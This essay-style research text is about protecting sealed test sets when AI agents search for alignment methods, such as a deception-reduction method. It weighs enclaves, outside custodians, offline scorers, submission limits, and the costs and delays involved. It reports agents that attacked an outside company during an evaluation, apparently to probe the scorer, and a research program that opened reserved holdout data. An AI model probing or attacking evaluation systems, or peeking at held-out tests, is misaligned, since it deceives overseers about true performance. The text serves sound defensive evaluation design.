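Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The laboratory and the custodian first agree on a scoring program. The processor then produces a signed record, called an attestation, that contains the running program's hash. Both sides check this hash, then send their files encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The program confirms that the method matches its registered hash, scores it, releases the planned results and erases the rest.

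The deception method would suit this arrangement well, because Gemma-2-2B is small enough for the ten trained models and a modest judge to run on one server. The judge also has to run inside the enclave, or its provider would see every item. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, often by tampering with the hardware, so neither the laboratory nor anyone it employs should host the server.

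In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its files into shares that look random, and several computers calculate the score together without any of them holding a complete file. This needs no special chip and is secure as long as the computers' owners don't pool their shares, but running a language model this way is many times slower than normal.

Neither technique protects the items before someone loads them. If the person who wrote the items also works for the laboratory, an enclave adds very little. The techniques are most useful when an outside custodian already has the items and the laboratory doesn't want to hand over its method.

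### Data that do not exist yet

Nobody can leak test data that do not exist yet, so waiting for new data is attractive where they arrive naturally, as in Shin's economic forecasts. Other test data can be generated on demand. The organisers of a contest on the platform AIcrowd explain in a forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, that they will rerun selected entries on randomly generated neural networks, with random seeds not used in earlier phases, and that only these results will decide the prizes. They will choose the number of networks after they know the finalists, to separate close entries. This is harmless as long as they choose the number before they see any results from the new networks.

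The organisers still have to keep their seeds private until the rerun. A laboratory could avoid this secrecy by freezing its generating program along with the method, then taking the seed from a public lottery drawn a week later. Nobody could know the items in advance, and anyone could regenerate them afterwards to check the score.

This works best when a program can produce everything that matters about an item, as it can with random networks. Deception items from a program would follow its templates, so agents with access to the program during the search could train a model to be honest in exactly those situations. People could write the deception items after the freeze instead, as long as they don't know how the method works. If they did, they might write items that the method handles unusually well or badly. The custodian should run the evaluation as soon as the items are ready, because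 from then on the items need guarding like any others.

### Written limits on use

A limit on how often people may use test data works only if a team can't get around it by opening more accounts. In 2015 the ImageNet image recognition challenge allowed two submissions a week to its test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a statement by the organisers, a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48. It made more than 40 of those submissions in one five-day period. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it not to take part for 12 months.

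The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for "this mistake", but after Baidu dismissed him, he told AIwire (2015) that "we didn't break any rules". A rule for agent searches should state explicitly that it covers the whole laboratory, however many accounts its agents use.

The limit was also too loose for a clean final test. If all the submissions had been equally good and their random errors independent, the best of 48 would have scored about 2.2 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 200 about 2.7. A team that obeyed the rule could therefore have gained most of the advantage of making 200 submissions. Weekly limits control server load and slow tuning, but they don't cap the total number of submissions.

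Most current custodians have no numerical limit at all:

| Data | Written rule on repeated use |
|---|---|
| ImageNet test server, 2015 | Two submissions a week |
| ARC Prize, Semi-Private set | No number; developers should not use it as a development tool |
| ARC Prize, Private set in the 2025 contest | Final results reported once, after closing |
| FrontierMath holdout | No limit in the terms that Epoch AI published |
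| MIDRC contest described by Armato and colleagues | Three algorithms per participant on the final test cases, scores withheld until the end |
| MIDRC's withheld fifth, described by Baughan and colleagues | No number; a random sample for each test |
| Company test data under FDA guidance | "A small fixed limit" for each case, with no number given |

Only the MIDRC contest fixes both the total number of uses and what participants learn along the way, the two quantities that the statistical bounds depend on. ARC Prize instead relies on its relationships with developers and on replacing its tasks. That is reasonable for tracking progress across the industry, but the scores it publishes can still guide a developer's next model. It also often tests a model at several reasoning levels, so one release can involve several uses of the sealed data.

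### Keeping the scorer off the network

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that agents that had attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A password is therefore poor protection for a sealed set on a server that agents can reach. The custodian should keep the items and the scoring script on a machine that is not connected to the agents' network. Ideally, the custodian should set up this machine only after the search ends.

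The method under test also needs to be isolated, because with network access it could send the sealed items out. The rules of one medical imaging contest, in *Eligibility and registration*, forbid entries from opening network connections or writing unauthorised files, and participants receive only overall scores. ARC Prize keeps web search off in its own tests because a search could leak its hidden puzzles.

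Full isolation is impossible when a developer offers its model only over the internet. With open weights, the custodian of the deception test could easily copy the frozen files to an offline machine, run them there with a judge model stored on the same machine, and take away only the results named in the plan.

### Whether to use an outside custodian

The strongest reason to use an outside custodian is that the laboratory never has the items, which makes secret runs much harder. The custodian can also vouch for a score in a way that Epoch could not in January 2025. Ning and colleagues' protocol requires an independent body for similar reasons.

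Cost is a serious objection. If each item takes half an hour to write and check, 1,000 items cost $25,000 at $50 an hour. The whole search by the nine agents in the weak-to-strong study cost less, about $18,000. Several laboratories could share the cost of a custodian, but they would have to pay for enough items to give each laboratory a different set.

Delay may matter more than money to a laboratory whose agents finish a search in two days. Custodians can shorten the delay by writing the test items during the search, since they don't need to know which method will be selected.

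Some laboratories will also refuse to hand over an unpublished method. MIDRC's prize winners had to deposit their algorithms in a public repository, and ARC Prize verifies community entries only if they are open source. A company may not accept such terms for a production model, in which case an enclave is worth the trouble. A laboratory that intends to publish its deception recipe anyway has little reason to refuse.

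With a single custodian, one careless employee could spoil the set for everyone, and a custodian who wanted a method to pass could swap some items after seeing the method. A laboratory can guard against swapping by having the custodian publish a salted commitment to the items before the search and reveal the items once the set is retired. It can reduce the other risks by having two groups write 500 items each and hold them separately. The combined result is about as precise as one from a single set of the same total size, and a large difference between the method's scores on the two halves would reveal a leak, a mistake, or a method that works on only one group's style of question.

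A custodian who depends on a laboratory for future work has a reason to please it, so the laboratory should pay the full fee before the evaluation, whatever the result.

Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory, or auditors it must admit by law, can inspect the log of an in-house server. This is an improvement, but staff may already have copied the items. To provide the same protection as a custodian, the evaluators or auditors would need sole control of the items, not just access, from the day the items are written.

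For a public claim about the deception method, we would choose two outside research groups, each with its own items and an offline machine. The in-house server would be enough for the selection set, because a leak there would lead the laboratory to pick a worse method but would not bias the final score.

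## What the commitment costs in research speed

A laboratory that adopts a sealed evaluation has to write a plan, which somebody else should check, pay people to write fresh test items, and wait for the score. It will sometimes lose a good method because of a fault it could have fixed. The search takes only two days, so even a modest delay can take up most of the schedule. Some of these drawbacks are much easier to avoid than others.

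### Waiting for the score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the deception search could run for up to 48 hours, or less if the scores stopped improving. Suppose such a search yields 150 scored methods and the custodian then takes seven days to return one sealed score. The seven days are an assumption, as we know of no published turnaround for this kind of scoring.

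If the laboratory waits for each result before it starts the next search, its agents work only two days out of every nine. They complete about 40 searches a year instead of 182, and score about 6,000 methods instead of 27,000.

A laboratory with several projects can avoid nearly all of this loss by rotating its agents among them. With five projects, the agents spend two days on each and return to the first after ten days, a day after its score arrived, so they are never idle. The ten alignment failures in the August study would supply more than enough projects. But rotating doesn't speed up any one project. Five successive deception searches, each with a sealed score, take 45 days if the agents wait for each score and 49 if they work on other projects in the meantime, compared with ten days if each search starts without waiting for the previous score.

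The laboratory can also start the next deception search immediately, on the assumption that the current method will pass. This doesn't contaminate anything, because the agents still see only development scores. If a quarter of methods fail, about a quarter of the follow-up work will have started from a method that doesn't work. That is usually better than leaving the agents idle 78% of the time.

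Most of the seven days would be staff time, since ten small models should need at most a few hours of computing to answer 1,000 questions each. A custodian with staff on hand could probably return the score within a day. Even a laboratory with one project would then keep its agents busy two days in three.

### Making fresh data

Writing the test items takes longer than searching or scoring. A $25,000 set of 1,000 items would take five people two and a half weeks of full-time work. A laboratory that ran ten deception searches a week and wanted a new set for each winning method would need 125 full-time writers.

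Now suppose the laboratory may use each set ten times. At one search a week, a set lasts ten weeks, and a year's supply costs about $130,000. Running ten searches a week would use up a set every week and raise the annual cost to $1.3 million. The laboratory can avoid this increase by comparing each week's ten winners on its selection set and submitting only the best one. The sealed set then lasts ten weeks however many searches the agents run.

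Fresh test data take much less work to obtain in some fields. In *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), agents invented watermarks for text written by language models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a detector with a secret key can recognise. The agents in the four main runs cost about $930 in total and produced 52 submissions. For the final test of two selected watermarks, the researchers drew 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated five new keys. They didn't have to write any test items, because researchers can test a watermark on almost any text.

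### Data that can be new only once

In other fields, money can't speed up the supply of fresh data. In *The Machine in the Lab*, Meiklejohn describes using an autonomous research program, built from language models, to develop a tool for fans of the band Goose. The tool listens to a live show and names the song the band is playing. He estimates that the program compressed weeks of programming into hours, but fresh data still came only when the band played. The August 2026 run had eleven shows in sixteen days.

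In *The Safeguards Have to Run* (2026), Meiklejohn describes how he first reserved 25 old recordings, every performance of five songs, for one final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method, because their only protection was a label in a data file.

A new show avoids this problem because its audio does not exist during development. On 13 August the tool identified the right song at least once in 10 of 12 performances, although the record is incomplete and the tool also switched songs wrongly three times. Once Meiklejohn uses a show to improve the tool, that show is no longer an independent test of later versions. An agent that produces a new version every few hours will therefore produce many more versions than there are new shows to test them on.

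Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, argues that opened data become unusable as a final test only for the claim they influenced and for later versions of the same method. A recording used to tune the song recogniser could still help test an unrelated tool for removing crowd noise. Similarly, an alignment laboratory could reuse its opened deception items to check whether a new privacy method makes a model less honest, as long as it had good records showing that the deception results did not influence the privacy method. After Meiklejohn abandoned his first two attempts, a later attempt still loaded 131 files left over from them while calculating a cutoff. Removing the files changed the cutoff only slightly, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

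This is one person's account of one project, so we can't infer from it how often such leaks happen. But it shows that the supply of new data can limit how fast a laboratory confirms its results, even when it gets scores quickly.

### Whether scarce submissions improve the search

Gloaguen and colleagues think that rationing official scores helped their agents search better in their watermark study, although it might make other laboratories' agents search less well. Their agents could test ideas freely on a public evaluation but had a limited number of submissions to a private grader. This limit is similar to a budget of sealed uses, except that the grader returned overall scores and so served as a development set.

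In one run, the researchers gave the first agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, all 11 submissions at once. In about four hours it used ten of them on one scheme and eight variants, submitting one variant twice. Eight later agents shared the last submission. They built and tested 15 new schemes locally before choosing one to submit. The researchers later ran all 15 through the private grader, and all passed its validity checks, so they were at least working watermarks.

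In the other run, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 used all four of its submissions on a single scheme. The researchers then gave each later agent one submission, and the 12 schemes submitted in this phase were all different. They also made the watermark much harder to remove by editing the text.

Two runs are weak evidence that scarcity caused the change. In both, the scarce phase came second, and the later agents inherited all the earlier code and results. An agent that reads about nine versions of one scheme has a good reason to try something else, however many submissions it has. The later phase also used many agents in fresh sessions, which may produce more varied ideas than one agent in a long session. Nobody ran a comparison in which later agents had plenty of submissions.

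The effect may also depend on the model. All 11 submissions from Gemini 3.8 Flash adjusted the settings of an existing watermark. Practical limits on submissions also helped little in the weak-to-strong study.

A better experiment would start many agents from the same point, randomly give each one submission or four, and compare their best schemes on fresh data. The existing runs are somewhat reassuring about speed, since the agents kept finding new and valid schemes with very few official scores. This probably depended on the agents having a good evaluation they could run themselves.

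### Losing a good method to a repairable fault

The Opus 5 run also had a fault that would have had serious consequences under strict single use. The private grader rejected the agent's first submission because its detector could flag unmarked text too often under some secret keys. The agent changed another part of the scheme, and the grader rejected that too. The agent then undid that change and multiplied the detector's p-values by 4, which makes the detector less likely to flag text, and this was apparently enough to pass.

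The rejection was correct, because a detector that wrongly flags people as having used AI does harm. But the fix was to change a single number, and under strict single use the laboratory would have needed a new sealed set to test that change.

For the deception method, a repair that takes an hour would be followed by another seven days of scoring, at a cost of $25,000. If the custodian had no spare set, the delay would be two and a half weeks longer. If one good method in ten has such a fault, the average for each good method is $2,500 and less than a day of scoring time. A laboratory with many methods can tolerate that, but the delay is painful for one with a single important method and a deadline.

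A rehearsal on dummy items should catch crashes and formatting errors, but it can miss other faults. The watermark agents could run the validity tests on public data before submitting, yet the first submission still failed. The private tests used text from more sources and languages and also checked a stricter threshold. The laboratory should therefore run every planned side-effect check on its selection set, which should be as varied as the sealed set.

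Registered reports allow some discretion in handling such faults. Under the rules of PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans for many journals, researchers must report an unforeseen problem before they finish collecting data. The person handling the paper may allow a minor change, but a larger one requires a new submission and another review. A custodian could apply the same rule until the sealed items are opened, but not afterwards, because whoever decided would then have seen the result.

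### Writing and checking the plan

We know of no figures for how long it takes to write a plan for an agent search. A laboratory that reuses a template could probably finish one in a few hours. Outside review takes far longer.

PCI Registered Reports tells authors to expect the first round to take about four to eight weeks, which is 14 to 28 times as long as the deception search. More rounds usually follow. In a survey that Registered Reports Community Feedback published as *PCI RR (Peer Community In Registered Reports)*, 16 of 36 authors reported two rounds before their plan was accepted, and 14 reported three or more. In the same survey, 18 of 20 reviewers said a review took several hours, and the other two said several days. The respondents volunteered, and 17 of the 20 reviewers were current or former staff of the service, so their answers may not be typical.

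Review can be much faster when people make it a priority. In March 2020 the journal *Royal Society Open Science* asked for registered reports on COVID-19 and recruited reviewers who promised to respond within 48 hours. Weinstein, Nguyen and Chambers (2020) report in *We were surprised to see that their loneliness, depression and anxiety did not increase* that the journal took just over a week to handle a plan, compared with the usual two to three months. This excludes the time researchers spent on revisions.

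Chambers and Dunn (2022) report that by September 2022 the journal had received 19 such submissions and accepted 15 of the plans. Reviewing the plan and the finished paper took a median of 28 days in total, compared with about 125 for the journal's regular articles. But nearly 1,000 reviewers had answered the call, more than 50 for every submission, and the journal was about to retire the scheme. An alignment laboratory couldn't count on finding that many willing reviewers for each two-day search.

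*Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes delay as a common worry about registered reports, particularly for students and researchers on short contracts. It also reports that early-career researchers lead 77–78% of submissions, so the delay evidently doesn't deter all of them.

Researchers can also schedule the review for a time when they would be waiting anyway. *The GLES Open Science Challenge 2021* describes a project on a German election survey in which researchers submitted their plans by the day before the election. Reviewers read the plans during the two months when the survey's staff were preparing the data for release. The researchers couldn't have started the analysis before then, so the review added little delay. For the deception method, reviewers could read the plan while the custodian's staff write the items.

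A laboratory that runs many similar searches should have one plan reviewed for all of them. PCI Registered Reports already lets researchers submit a single plan for a long programme and publish several papers from it, if they say in advance which parts will become separate papers. Reviewers could approve an alignment laboratory's metric, baseline, statistical test and rule for crashes just once, and the laboratory would then add only the hashes and the date for each new method. A two-month review spread over 40 searches comes to about a day and a half per search, and the agents can keep exploring during the review.

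### When AI capabilities advance quickly

The main objection to these delays is that alignment research has little time. Anthropic began its April 2026 summary of the weak-to-strong study by asking how alignment can keep up with models that improve faster and faster. If agents can find a better method every two days, a laboratory that confirms one every nine days may be working on problems that newer models no longer have.

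The usual reply is that only claims need to wait. The agents can keep exploring, and colleagues can read the leaderboard and try the leading method, as long as nobody presents its development score as a final result. We find this mostly convincing. A week's delay also matters less if methods carry over to newer models, and Anthropic reports that the best methods from the August study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents trained.

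Skipping the checks can also waste time. Meiklejohn's program had built a whole account of how the band improvises before he had it test its improvisation detector on 44 separate performances. The detector was labeling composed passages as improvisation, and he stopped that line of work. An earlier test might have saved much of the effort. But a separate test doesn't catch every mistake. His second attempt failed because it measured the wrong thing, and he points out that a perfectly clean test set would not have fixed that.

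The reply is weakest when a developer must act on the result soon. If the deception method is meant for a model due for release next week, waiting for the sealed score delays either the release or the use of the method. Waiting still seems right in most cases, because a method can pass the search's own checks and still damage the model, and that damage is harder to undo after release. In an emergency, a developer could reasonably use the method first and run the sealed test afterwards, provided it says that the method is unconfirmed and decides beforehand what it will do if the method fails.

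### Cheaper designs

A laboratory can reduce the costs by using each sealed set several times, by renewing the data on a fixed schedule, or by testing only the methods it is about to deploy. The table compares these designs, again assuming sets of 1,000 items at $25 per item.

| Design | Items per year, one search a week | Items per year, ten searches a week | Yearly cost at ten searches a week |
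|---|---|---|---|
| A new set for every search's winner | 52,000 | 520,000 | $13 million |
| Ten uses of each set | 5,200 | 52,000 | $1.3 million |
| A new set every month, used once | 12,000 | 12,000 | $300,000 |
| Final tests before deployment only, four a year | 4,000 | 4,000 | $100,000 |

Using each set ten times is the cheapest way to test every winner, but it makes the results less precise and delays their publication. Even with pass-or-fail answers, ten adaptive uses widen the error margin from 4.3 points to 7.3. The laboratory must also keep the exact scores secret until it retires the set, so at one search a week, the first method's score stays secret for nine more weeks. This design is best for a laboratory that mainly needs quick decisions about which methods to keep.

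With a new test set every month, the laboratory scores only the month's best method and can publish the exact result immediately. A method finished at a random time waits about two weeks on average for the next set, plus the time for scoring. This wait doesn't grow when the agents work faster. Waiting for the next model to come out works similarly, except that other companies decide the dates. One month's items may be harder than another's, so the custodian should run the same baseline on every set.

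Testing only before deployment slows research least and puts the effort where a mistake would do the most harm. But until then the laboratory has no independent check on the methods its agents build on, and a year of follow-up searches could start from a method that scored well by chance. The pressure to release is also greatest just before deployment, so the laboratory should schedule the test early enough that a failure doesn't force it to either miss the release date or ignore the result.

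For a laboratory running ten deception searches a week, we would combine the last two designs. Each month, the laboratory would use a new set to test the method it most wants to publish or build on. It would also use a separate set for any method going into a released model. At four releases a year, this costs about $400,000, less than a third of the cost of testing every winner on sets that are each used ten times.
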